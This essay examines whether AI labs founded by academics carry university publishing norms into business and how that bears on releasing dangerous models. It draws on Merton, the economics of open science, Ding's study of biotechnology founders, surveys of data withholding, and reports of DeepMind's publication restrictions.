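# University-born AI labs and the release of dangerous capabilities

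## What are academic release norms, and which AI labs come from universities?

Academic release norms are the expectations in universities that researchers will publish their findings promptly and in full. Computer scientists are now also expected to share the code, data and trained models behind a result, and increasingly do, so that others can check it and build on it. Several companies that develop large AI models grew out of university research groups or have founders who came directly from academic posts. Those founders brought the habit of publishing into businesses that have their own reasons for secrecy. Some AI models have also gained dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, such as building software exploits or helping to make pathogens. Whether the habit of publishing survives business secrecy and these dangers depends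 partly on what sustained it at the university.

### Merton's norm of shared findings

In the classic sociological account, *The Normative Structure of Science*, Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that he thought bind scientists: judging claims without regard to who makes them, sharing findings, disinterestedness and organised scepticism. He called the sharing norm "communism", in the sense of common ownership. He argued that a discovery belongs to the community because it rests on the work of many other people, living and dead, and that the discoverer keeps only the recognition. For example, Boyle's law bears his name, but his heirs have no say over who uses it.

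"Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," Merton wrote. His example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley judged such a man "selfish and anti-social", even though Cavendish gained nothing by his silence. Scientists must publish to gain recognition, and it goes to whoever publishes first. They therefore fight hard over priority, as the supporters of Newton and Leibniz did over calculus.

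Merton attributed scientists' good conduct to the institution of science rather than to unusual personal virtue. Peers check the work, colleagues punish breaches, and training instils a conscience. A professor who starts a company keeps that conscience, but peers presumably lose much of their influence once the professor's income depends on customers and investors.

Merton described the conflict between open science and business in 1942. He noted that patents give inventors the right to keep others from using an invention, and that a US court had allowed inventors to withhold their knowledge from the public altogether. Some scientists, including Einstein, took out patents themselves, which Merton interpreted as a defensive step to keep the work available. He hardly discusses danger in the essay. He makes no exception for findings too harmful to share, and mentions Hiroshima only in a footnote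 he added later.

### Open science and commercial research

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David asked why a norm of giving discoveries away should be stable. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, a 1985 discussion paper, they distinguished science from technology by how urgently each community discloses what it learns, not by how abstract or practical the knowledge is. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) restated the argument. It uses "Science", with a capital letter, for the institutions that treat knowledge as a public good, and "Technology" for those that treat it as private capital and seek to profit from possessing it exclusively. The same person could work on the same problem under either arrangement.

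The argument starts from the fact that one person's use of knowledge leaves just as much for everyone else. Once a discovery exists, society does best if everybody can use it. But free use cuts the discoverer's profit, and with it the incentive to do the work, so public bodies pay for research instead. These funders cannot see how hard a scientist is thinking, and a flat fee would pay idle and hard-working scientists the same, so they have to reward results. The reward also has to go to whoever publishes first, because a runner-up could have copied the published answer and claimed to have found it independently. Since most researchers are rarely first, universities add a fixed salary, usually for teaching.

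Under these rules, scientists can collect the reward only by disclosing their discoveries. A scientist who gives a discovery away still owns the credit for it. The incentive is imperfect, and scientists still hide partial results for fear that a rival will finish the work first. Firms have an incentive to keep discoveries secret, because disclosure lets competitors share the profit.

Barba Navaretti and colleagues compare medieval Indian logicians with European scholars. The Indian logicians relied on patrons and pupils for their income, and they guarded what they knew. European scholars were funded by the Church, which favoured open transfer of texts. The comparison is an untested sketch, but it suggests that how openly researchers share their work depends on who funds them. If so, a research group that moves from grants to shareholder funding should become more secretive even if its members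 stay the same.

David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, warned that the norms do not necessarily describe how scientists behave, even those who publicly endorse them. He also distinguished defence research, where access to findings is restricted for reasons other than profit. AI companies with dangerous models may have both commercial and non-commercial reasons for secrecy.

### What a lab can release

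An AI lab has more to give away than a finding, and each item puts something different into other people's hands.

| Release | What outsiders get | Can the lab withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | An account of methods and results, in as much detail as the lab chooses | No |
| Code | Programs for training or running a model | No, once others have copies |
| Data | The material from which the model learned | No, once others have copies |
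| Hosted access | Use of the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor and filter requests | Yes |
| Weights | The trained model itself, to run, copy and modify | No, once others have copies |

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases advertised as "open" include only the weights, without the training data or the full code. By academic standards such releases are only partly open, since other researchers can use the model but cannot reproduce it. For misuse, the weights matter most, because the developer has already done the expensive work of training. Someone with only the paper and the code would still need data, skill and a great deal of computing power.

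Open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because anyone who has downloaded the file can keep it and post it elsewhere, even after the original is deleted. A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, so users can weaken it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Fine-tuning costs little, and users can even weaken the safeguards by accident. Licence terms forbid some uses, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

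A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a hosted model can block requests, suspend accounts or switch the model off. If the weights are already public, it can only warn people. A developer using staged release, which means widening access in steps and testing between them, therefore has to offer hosted access before releasing the weights.

Papers carry some risk too. David observed of inventions in general that "the knowledge that something can be done is itself an important step" towards working out how. If a lab announces only that a model can break into a certain kind of system, competitors and attackers already know where to look.

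### Three kinds of origin

The term "university-born" covers two rather different histories, and both need comparing with a lab that has neither.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of a university laboratory. Tang Jie, a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University, founded it in 2019 to turn his laboratory's results into products, according to Wallstreetcn's *挤爆了！智谱创始人唐杰清华开课首日座无虚席*, a news item about his machine-learning course. He is still a professor there and is also the company's chief scientist. Z.ai's Hong Kong share offering raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised on it. The company had lost $329 million on revenue of $27.3 million in the first half of 2025 (Caixin Global, 2025), and Tang now answers to shareholders who will want it to close that gap.

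DeepMind is an example of a company that had academic founders but did not set out to develop a university's technology. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met as researchers at University College London and started the company in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. The case is borderline because Hassabis had earlier run a video-game studio and Suleyman did not come from research. Google has also owned DeepMind since 2014, so any influence from the founders' academic backgrounds has operated under Google's ownership for most of the company's history.

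Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 out of High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded, so it has neither origin. That makes it a useful comparison, but it still has ties to academia. It has hired many researchers fresh from Chinese universities, and academic habits can enter a company through its staff as well as its founders.

Other companies are harder to classify. The Information's *A Tsinghua Professor’s Stealth LLM Startup Hits $1.4 Billion Valuation* describes Naive AI, a "secretive" model developer founded by another Tsinghua professor. Having a professor as founder does not establish whether a company's technology came from a university group, as Z.ai's did, or whether the founder brought only training and contacts.

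### Four explanations of what labs release

A lab's origin is only one possible reason for its openness. Z.ai, DeepMind and DeepSeek also differ in ownership, and DeepMind is in a different country from the other two, so simply comparing the three cannot isolate the effect of a university background. At least four explanations are possible.

**Inherited academic norms.** Founders' early choices have lasting effects on an organisation, which management researchers call founder imprinting. Waverly Ding's *The Impact of Founder Professional Education Background* provides some evidence of this in biotechnology, linking founders with doctorates to firms that publish. If the same holds in AI, a university-born lab should go on publishing after rivals have begun to profit from its work and after comparable labs of other origins have stopped. This fits Tang's public argument, reported by Popa (2026)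 in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, that security in AI comes from openness and not from barriers. But the founder of a company known for open models would have reason to say so anyway.

**Commercial strategy.** A firm can publish some results for business benefit and keep others secret, a practice known as selective revealing. Open weights can advertise a company and bring developers to its paid services. Z.ai, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas, made a version of this case to investors in its results for 2025, where it connected its rankings, including first place worldwide among open-source models, with "core pricing power". A results filing focuses on money, so this is weak evidence about motive, but it is better evidence that openness and profit were aligned for Z.ai in 2025. If commerce drives release, openness should last while it pays, and a lab should close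 the models that customers would otherwise buy.

Rising training costs, or shared alarm about what the newest models can do, could push every developer to tighten or loosen releases at about the same time, whatever their origin. In mid-2025 there was little sign of such coordination. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for releasing weights, and noted that one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to open. Labs can still move together without a written standard, so the useful evidence is whether they changed their release practices at about the same time.

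**State policy.** Governments can permit, encourage or forbid release. If their policies explain what labs release, labs should differ by country. Z.ai and DeepSeek would behave alike despite their different founders, and both would change their release practices when Beijing changed its rules. Such a change is possible, since Popa reports that Tang argued for openness just as Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. National rules already differed a year earlier. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code advised developers to take safety measures before releasing either open or closed models, while China's rules dealt mostly with content control, intellectual property and user rights. The United States had no enforceable framework specifically for open weights.

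These explanations can all be partly true, and most release decisions fit more than one of them. DeepSeek has published the weights of its R1 model, so openness at Z.ai is not by itself evidence that the company inherited its norms from a university. When open weights bring in customers, academic norms and commercial strategy both lead to release. Secrecy is just as ambiguous, because offering a dangerous model only through a company's own servers both limits misuse and lets the company charge for access.

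A fair test therefore needs cases where a lab's release decision went against its commercial interest. If a university-born lab gave away a model it could have sold at a good price, while a similar lab in the same country kept its model closed, inherited norms would be the natural explanation. If a lab withheld weights whose release would have won it business, commerce could not explain the decision, and concern about harm or pressure from the state would become more plausible. Such clear cases are rare. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model that learned to exploit software, is of interest because its capability could do serious damage, which gave a university-born company with a record of openness a reason to withhold it.

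## Do companies founded by scientists publish more?

Biotechnology companies founded by scientists did publish more, at least in their first years. Waverly Ding's *The Impact of Founder Professional Education Background* comes close to directly testing whether founders carry the academic habit of publishing into business. Ding compared 512 young American biotechnology firms and found that those with more PhDs among their founders were more likely to publish research. The finding is reasonably solid for those firms, but applying it to an AI company with a dangerous model requires several further inferences, some of them weak.

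### How Ding measured openness

Ding studied dedicated biotechnology firms with US headquarters that started between 1969 and 2000 and filed a prospectus, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. She used the prospectuses' short biographies of founders and executives, and searched industry directories and the internet for founders they left out. Of the 1,090 founders, 540 had a PhD and 149 had a medical degree.

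Ding used "open science" to mean a policy of letting a company's researchers do basic science and publish the results in academic journals. She could not observe when a firm adopted such a policy, so she counted a firm as an adopter if it had published at least one paper in an indexed journal by the fifth year after its founding. Ding writes that 42% of firms had published none by then, though her results table lists 208 such firms, which is nearer 41%. Another third had one to five papers, and the remaining quarter had six to 90.

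These firms had good reason to hesitate, because publishing creates scooping risk, the chance that a competitor profits from what a firm has made public. In 1984 researchers at Cistron Biotechnology submitted a paper to *Nature* that contained the gene sequence of an immune-system protein. One of the reviewers, the head of research at a competitor, Immunex, allegedly copied the sequence into an Immunex patent application. Cistron sued and won a $21 million settlement in 1996. Ding thought the risk was greatest for new firms, which have neither the lawyers nor the money for such a lawsuit.

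Executives told her that they screened employees' manuscripts and released only a fraction. Screening committees had stopped many employees from presenting work that a respected conference had accepted. A firm that Ding counted as practising open science may therefore have kept most of its results secret. That is closer to selective revealing than to the academic norm of release. Ding did not claim to measure how open the adopters were.

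### What the main estimate means

Ding's main model is a logit, which works with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Her estimate has this form:

log(odds of publishing) = 0.862 × (share of founders with PhDs) + other factors

The share of founders with PhDs ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Moving from 0 to 1 adds 0.862 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. The working paper mistakenly attributes this increase to "an additional percent" of PhD founders, but one more percentage point raises the odds by less than 1%.

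Multiplying the odds by 2.4 changes the probability less than it may sound. If a firm without PhD founders had an even chance of publishing, a similar firm whose founders all had PhDs would have a chance of about 70%. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.287 gives a 95% confidence interval for the multiple of roughly 1.3 to 4.2, so the effect could be modest or very large.

Ding also counted papers, because a firm can gain a single publication by accident when a recent graduate joins and updates the affiliation on a paper. In the two models that used counts, all-PhD teams had 2.0 and 2.3 times as many papers as teams without PhDs, so such accidents do not seem to explain the result.

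*Management Science* published the study in 2011 as *The Impact of Founders' Professional-Education Background*, with the same 512 firms and the same main finding. The coefficients here are from the working paper.

Her models controlled for the firm's technology area, founding period, patents, finances, and university collaborations, among other things. Two of these controls matter for comparing labs of different origins.

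A founder's academic post is closer than a doctorate to what makes a lab university-born. Ding recorded the share of founders who had come from a university post or from a firm that published regularly. That share predicted publishing when she left doctorates out of the model. Once she included them, the estimate fell by more than a third and she could no longer distinguish it from zero. Founders' training seems to have mattered more than their last employer, although the two overlap, and her measure of previous work groups professors with people from companies that published regularly.

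The study also controlled for whether a firm had split off from an existing company. These spin-offs were not clearly more likely to publish at all, but they published about 2.4 times as many papers as independent firms in one count model and about 1.6 times as many in the other. The larger difference is as big as the one that an all-PhD team made. So even in biotechnology, scientist founders were only one source of openness, and a firm with a corporate parent could publish a great deal.

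Firms with PhD founders may also have differed in ways that no control captured. Scientists might have chosen fields where publishing benefits firms. Ding tried to address this by comparing firms within the same broad technology area. Scientists who start companies are not typical scientists, either. *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?* (Stuart and Ding, 2006) examines how having colleagues in commercial science influences whether university life scientists found biotechnology companies or join their advisory boards. If such colleagues make scientists more likely to go into business, the founders in Ding's sample may have been more comfortable with commercial secrecy than the professors who stayed in academia. The academic habit of publishing would then have persisted in a group where it was already weaker than average.

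### Crowded fields and publishing competitors

If PhD founders publish only when they have nothing to lose, their firms should publish no more than others where the risk of being scooped is high. Ding tested this by counting each firm's potential imitators, meaning the other companies working in its main technology area when it started. The count included private, foreign and pharmaceutical companies as well as those in her sample.

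Firms in crowded areas generally published less, but the reduction depended on who had founded them. In Ding's model, each additional competitor changes the log odds of publishing by −0.008 for a team without PhDs, −0.0035 for a half-PhD team, and +0.001 for an all-PhD team. For the team without PhDs, 50 more competitors cut the odds by 33%. The table compares the three kinds of team, using the main model in the middle columns and the crowding model in the last.

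| Founders with PhDs | Odds of publishing, relative to a team with none | Chance of publishing, if a team with none has 50% | Change in odds with 50 more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 50% | −33% |
| Half | 1.5 | 61% | −16% |
| All | 2.4 | 70% | +5% |

The small rise for all-PhD teams is not good evidence that scientists publish more because imitators are close by. It is the difference between two small, rounded coefficients, and nothing else in the study suggests such an effect. The broader pattern is more believable but still tentative, because the difference between the teams' reactions was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only one of the two models of paper counts. In the other model and in the logit, it was significant only at the 10% level.

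A firm may also publish more because its competitors do. Ding scored each firm on how far its competitors had already begun to publish when it started, giving more weight to those with the most similar products. Firms with higher scores published more, but their founders' education made less difference. At a score of zero, an all-PhD team's odds of publishing were about eight times those of a team without PhDs. They were about twice as high at the average score of 0.70, and the difference disappeared at around 1.1.

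Ding suggests that scientists are more likely to see the point of publishing while it is still unusual. In this account, once competitors publish and hire better people or attract university collaborators as a result, other firms have to follow, whoever their founders are. The evidence that founders' backgrounds matter less once competitors publish is mixed. The effect appeared in the logit and in one of the count models, but not clearly in the other. The claim became more cautious between the two versions of the study, and the published abstract refers only to "some evidence" for it.

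If AI companies follow the same pattern, a company's origin should matter least where everyone releases models and most where openness is rare. If open weights had become common around Z.ai and DeepSeek, the similarity between the two companies would be unsurprising and would not prove that academic origins never mattered. Ding suggested that PhD founders had helped spread open science through biotechnology. If scientists bring a norm into an industry and it later becomes ordinary business practice, comparing firms will reveal little about where the norm came from.

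### Why a doctorate might matter

Ding proposed four reasons why PhD founders would favour publishing. Doctoral training may have taught them to value it, in line with Merton's norm of shared findings. Their training may also have taught them how publishing helps a company, for example by making recruitment easier and improving its grasp of outside research. Some founders want to keep their standing among scientists, which requires papers. Founders' friends and former classmates also tend to be academics or other scientist-founders, who reinforce the preference and pass on advice about how to publish from within a company. Ding expected values to matter somewhat but thought them "far from being the sole driver".

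Ding's data cannot show which of these reasons is right, because each would lead firms with more PhD founders to publish more, and the share of PhDs is her only measure of any of them. But the number of papers the founders had written before starting the firm made no detectable difference, so the effect probably didn't come only from prolific professors continuing to publish under a company address. Each formal alliance with a university raised the odds of publishing by about 30%, and the PhD effect remained after Ding controlled for these alliances, though the founders' networks could still have had an effect through informal contacts.

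The two comparisons with competitors also don't establish whether scientist founders publish more because of their values or because of their knowledge and networks. Founders who publish out of conviction should accept the risk of being scooped, as the PhD teams seem to have done, but founders who simply saw larger benefits in publishing would accept it too. The founder effect faded as publishing spread, which fits the knowledge and networks explanation rather well, since nobody needs a doctorate or well-placed friends to learn about a common practice. It also fits the values explanation if the firms without scientists were just catching up.

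A founder's reason for publishing affects whether the lab will continue when publishing hurts the company. A founder who feels bound to share findings may continue anyway. One who publishes to recruit people will stop when there are easier ways to recruit them. A founder who wants scientific standing might be content to publish a few respectable papers and keep the company's best model private.

### Scientists who accept lower pay to publish

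Some scientists who join companies as employees also want to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied whether researchers accept lower wages in return for doing science at work. Comparing salaries across scientists gives the wrong answer, because the most able tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Stern therefore held ability constant by comparing the job offers that each biologist had received at the end of postdoctoral training.

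Job offers with more science paid less, even among jobs outside universities. This result depended heavily on comparing offers made to the same person, as one would expect if differences in ability had been hiding the trade-off.

A company can thus save on wages by letting its scientists publish. This makes it harder to tell academic values from commercial strategy, because the scientists may sincerely value publishing while the company allows it in order to hire them for less pay. The savings also give a firm without academic founders a reason to publish. Some of DeepSeek's recruits from universities may have cared about publishing, whatever the company's owner thought.

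*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, estimated how much extra pay each would want to take an industry job that restricted publishing instead of one that allowed it. The amount varied, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Scientists who saw papers mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more.

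A company can pay researchers to accept not publishing, though it has to pay the most to the people it probably most wants. A rich AI company may be able to afford this, but a poorer one that relies on open research to attract staff would find it harder to stop publishing.

### How long founders' influence lasts

Ding followed firms for only five years, which is too short to show that a founder's preferences last. Stronger evidence comes from Stanford research on how young technology companies manage people. According to Ding's working paper, James Baron and colleagues followed about 170 Silicon Valley start-ups and found that founders had quite distinct "blueprints" for how a company should work. This was true even of firms in the same niche with similar business strategies, so market conditions alone had not determined how the firms were organised.

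Later papers from the same group studied how these early choices affected the companies as they grew. *Labor Pains* (2001), by Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, linked changes in a young firm's employment model to higher staff turnover. That suggests one way a founder's choice can outlast the founder's enthusiasm for it. People join because of how the company works, and some leave if it changes. If researchers accepted lower pay because they could publish, a company that stopped letting them publish would risk losing them or would have to pay more.

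This is an inference from two separate lines of research. The Stanford work was about employment and management, and was not designed to explain what companies disclose. Z.ai and DeepMind are also well past the age at which Ding stopped counting.

One scientist founder may not be enough, either. *How do Scientists Contribute to the Performance of Innovative Start‐ups?* (2018) found that the habits of a scientific career carried over into "open innovation", a broader practice than journal publishing in which firms exchange knowledge with outsiders, only when a company had several founders with scientific careers. Ding's models similarly use the share of founders with PhDs, so a scientist who founds a company with three businesspeople has a quarter of the effect of an all-scientist team. By this reasoning, a famous professor at the top of an AI company is weak evidence that the company will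 behave like a university department.

### What carries over to AI

No study since 2020 appears to have repeated Ding's test on AI companies. The closest in design is *Free range startups?* (Chattopadhyay, Honoré and Won, 2025), which compared how many different markets the technology of AI start-ups with and without academic founders could serve, using a sample of 988. Start-ups with academic founders scored 12% higher on average, according to the Gies College of Business (2025), where Chattopadhyay teaches. The researchers attributed the difference to the general knowledge that basic research produces. Academic origin therefore does seem to affect AI companies, but a company whose technology has many uses doesn't necessarily give it away. The researchers also collected publication data, so their sample might support a version of Ding's test.

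Other recent work has counted AI companies' papers without comparing founders. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a preprint by John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, and his team. They looked at all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. The most-cited 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone received nearly 40%, but only eight of its about 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the team's criteria.

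These companies look more secretive than Ding's biotechnology firms, but the counts are not really comparable. Ioannidis's team counted only papers with a leading author from the company and did not stop at the company's fifth year. They also left out blog posts, technical reports, code and model weights, where many AI companies put their results. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told 许 that where results are published matters less than whether others get enough code, data or weights to check the work and build on it. Counting papers could rank a company that gives away its best model below one that publishes theory and keeps every model private.

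Ding's own measure, whether a firm published at least one paper in five years, has the same weakness to a greater degree. That threshold was meaningful in biotechnology, where about two in five firms didn't meet it. Meeting it would show almost nothing about what an AI company releases, since a paper may describe a minor result and leave out everything needed to reproduce the main product.

Commercial incentives differ too. Pharmaceutical companies can patent a discovery and then publish it, and in Ding's data the firms with more patents were also more likely to publish. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told 许 that AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models is often cited as a warning, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid it for them. The risk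 of being scooped is therefore probably higher in AI than it was for most of Ding's firms. Her crowding result suggests that scientist founders would stand out more in AI as a result, although it is one of her less certain findings.

Some AI start-ups publish for reasons that have little to do with their founders' scientific training. One interviewee in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) said that their company released models and papers to "show that we're a legitimate scientific company". Any founder with sceptical customers could publish for the same reason.

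The sample is also limited to firms that got far enough to seek a stock market listing, and Ding acknowledged that they were probably more successful than the average start-up. She argued that this mattered little because she was studying strategy, not performance. That is fair unless publishing helps some kinds of firm survive and harms others. For instance, investors might have backed open science only when scientists were in charge, and firms that tried it without them might have failed before filing a prospectus. Ding answered that such a preference should have strengthened the link between PhDs and publishing as open science became familiar, but she found the reverse. Her answer relies on the comparison that she presents cautiously in the published abstract. Among AI developers, the sample is a reasonable match for Z.ai, which has sold shares to the public, but a poor one for a privately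 funded company.

The largest gap is that Ding's study doesn't cover findings that could hurt people. A founder who publishes despite the risk of being scooped is risking the company's own money. When a lab releases the weights of a model that can break into software, most of the risk falls on strangers. Founders who accept the first kind of risk may or may not be careless about the second, and their scientific training could even have made them more careful. Ding's data can't show which, because a firm that published 20 harmless papers and withheld one dangerous result would have counted as fully committed to open science.

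## How does commerce lead researchers to withhold results?

Researchers with commercial interests can lose a patent, a lead over a competitor or a sponsor's goodwill by publishing early, so they tend to wait, leave things out or publish nothing. The best measurements of this come from the life sciences. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let US universities own the patents on discoveries made with federal money, and by the 1990s many biologists were working under both academic norms and commercial incentives.

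### How often academic scientists withhold results

David Blumenthal and his colleagues (1997) mailed a questionnaire to 3,394 life scientists at the 50 universities that received the most money from the US National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 replied. About 20% said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. About 9% said they had refused to share results with other academic scientists. The reasons for delaying publication included patent applications and disputes over who owned a discovery, but also the wish to protect a scientific lead, which scientists can have without a commercial interest.

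Surveyed scientists who were commercialising their research had about three times the odds of having delayed a publication, and about two and a half times the odds of having refused to share. For those in a research relationship with a company, the odds of having delayed a publication were only about a third higher. If 15% of scientists with neither tie had delayed a paper, these estimates would imply about 19% of those with company research ties and about 36% of those commercialising their work. The survey can't establish that commerce caused the secrecy, since scientists with valuable results have more reason both to commercialise them and to protect them. But a personal stake in a product seems to matter more than company research funding, and the founder of a university-born lab has about as large a stake as a scientist can have.

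Eric Campbell, Blumenthal and their colleagues also surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at 100 universities about the refusals they had received, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Of the geneticists who had asked another academic for data, materials or information about a published result, 47% had been refused at least once in three years.

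But *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) reported that academics turned down only 10% of such requests. Both figures can be right because people make more than one request. If each request has a 10% chance of refusal, someone who makes six has a 47% chance of being refused at least once (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). Still, 28% of geneticists said refusals had left them unable to confirm published research.

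Only 12% of the geneticists admitted to refusing a request themselves. Many of those who had withheld something on purpose gave reasons that didn't involve a company: 80% said that producing the material took too much effort, 64% that they were protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% that they were protecting their own.

Most withholding of unpublished results in academic genetics would apparently also have happened without any companies. *Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002) reports a survey of 1,820 members of genetics departments, about 30% of whom had withheld such results from other academics. Of those who had, 75% said protecting their students' ability to publish was a very important reason, 67% said the same of protecting their own, and 21% of honouring an agreement with an industrial sponsor. Commerce did make some difference, as 19% of geneticists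 who stood to gain personally usually or always withheld results at professional conferences, compared with 12% of those without company ties.

The academic norm of releasing results applies most strongly to finished work, and even then scientists break it fairly often. So a university-born lab that publishes late and keeps its data to itself may be doing what some of its founders' former colleagues did. Computer science may have been more open to begin with, though. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a national survey of trainees, concluded that withholding was a bigger problem in the life sciences than in chemical engineering or computer science.

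### What patents do to published findings

Licence terms can make a published finding hard to use. In the early 1980s Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart at Harvard engineered a mouse that was highly susceptible to cancer. They published the work in 1984, and Harvard received a patent in 1988. DuPont, which held the licence, demanded rights over what other scientists made with the mouse and asked to review their publications.

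*Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2005) tested whether patents generally discourage later research. It examined 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999. For 169 of them, the researchers or their employers also obtained a US patent on the same discovery. The patent was granted an average of 37.5 months after the article was published, so other scientists had access to the same finding both before and after it was patented.

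The method, called difference in differences, compares two changes:

effect of the patent = change in citations to patented articles after the grant − change expected from unpatented articles of the same age

Subtracting the expected change matters because citations rise and fall as an article ages. Murray and Stern found that the citation rate fell by 9% to 17% after the patent grant, and the journal version (Murray and Stern, 2007) put the fall at roughly 10% to 20%. An article on course for ten citations a year would lose one or two. The drop appeared mainly in articles with no author from industry. Murray and Stern suggest that readers expect a company's paper to have a patent behind it but don't expect this of a university's paper.

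Citations are an indirect measure, since some researchers may have abandoned a project while others may have carried on in private or simply left out the reference. The original articles were already in print, so their findings had not been withheld. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the surveys do, which is that other researchers benefit somewhat less from a published finding when it becomes commercial property.

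### Do academics who patent publish less?

In *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction*, Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009) followed 3,862 academic life scientists and found that those who patented published more. Only 473 of the scientists had patents, according to Azoulay and colleagues' 2006 working paper, which covers careers between 1968 and 1999.

In a simple comparison in the working paper, patenters published 48% more than similar scientists who had not patented. Much of that gap existed before they patented, because productive scientists are more likely to patent, especially after a good year. The researchers therefore estimated each scientist's probability of patenting from earlier publications, research topic, employer and other characteristics, and gave more weight to those whose patenting, or lack of it, was unexpected. This made the two groups more alike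 and reduced the estimate to 27%. Comparing the same scientists before and after their first patent gave an estimate of 22%. Both figures could still be too high if an unmeasured factor, such as a promising new idea, led to both patents and papers.

Patenting did not reduce how much these scientists published, and the quality of their papers barely changed, but they moved modestly towards topics on which others had patented. The share of their papers with a co-author from a company rose by 29%, though from a low base, as the sample average was 7.5%.

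These results conflict with the surveys less than they first appear to. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers but did not measure how late each one was, what its authors left out, or whether they answered requests for materials. A professor can publish five papers a year while delaying each one by seven months and refusing to share the mice used in the research. Blumenthal found withholding more common among both the most productive and the most entrepreneurial scientists.

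### How results get held back

Patent timing is the most innocent cause. In many countries, an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent loses the right to one. The United States allows a year's grace after publication, but a scientist who also wants patents abroad has to file before publishing. Campbell and Bendavid surveyed senior technology transfer officers at 100 universities, who handle patents and licences, and 79 replied. In the previous year, 94% had seen at least one foreign patent application fail because a researcher had already published, and 82% had seen this happen to a US application. Half had lost a commercial partner over a publication. These officers had reason to ask researchers to delay publishing, but that reason disappears once the application is filed.

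An inventor gets a patent in exchange for describing the invention, while a trade secret keeps its value only as long as nobody else learns it. An AI company that cannot rely on patents to protect a training method therefore has no date after which it can publish the method without losing that value. About half of the technology transfer officers did not think academic scientists needed to avoid trade secrecy altogether.

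Employers can also screen manuscripts, as Ding's biotechnology firms did. Screening probably suppresses more papers than employers reject, since a researcher who expects a refusal may never start writing.

Contracts can also let a company that sponsors university research delay publication. Campbell and Bendavid report that more than 80% of life-science companies supporting such research said their agreements sometimes required academics to keep results secret until a patent application was filed. An NIH review of such relationships found that a fifth let the company delay publication for more than six months. Some sponsors went further, such as Boots Pharmaceutical, which tried to prevent researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug Synthroid worked no better than generic versions.

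According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, most American and Canadian research universities now limit such terms through written policies. These allow only short publication delays, usually under six months, so that sponsors can remove their own confidential information and prepare patents. In 2001, only 47% of the officers in Campbell and Bendavid's survey reported a rule against delays longer than a patent application needed. These policies no longer protect a professor who moves research into a company, where the person who wants results withheld is usually the employer rather than a sponsor the university could overrule.

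Selective revealing, in which a company publishes only what benefits it, can involve all of these methods. Murray and Stern observed that industrial researchers were publishing more of their work, often for strategic purposes. Each paper may be accurate, but the published record will mislead if unfavourable results are missing. Academics do this too. In Blumenthal's survey, 28% of those who had delayed publication, or about one in 18 of all respondents, did so partly to slow the spread of unwanted results.

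### DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind, a lab with an academic reputation, introduced stricter manuscript screening. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had become much harder for the lab's researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals before they could publish, according to a summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months.

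Some of the restrictions were more about avoiding embarrassment than protecting technical secrets. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, management would not allow papers that compared Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, unfavourably with its competitors. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions unpublished work on weaknesses in Google's and OpenAI's models. If those accounts are right, DeepMind was choosing which results to reveal, much as Boots had wanted to.

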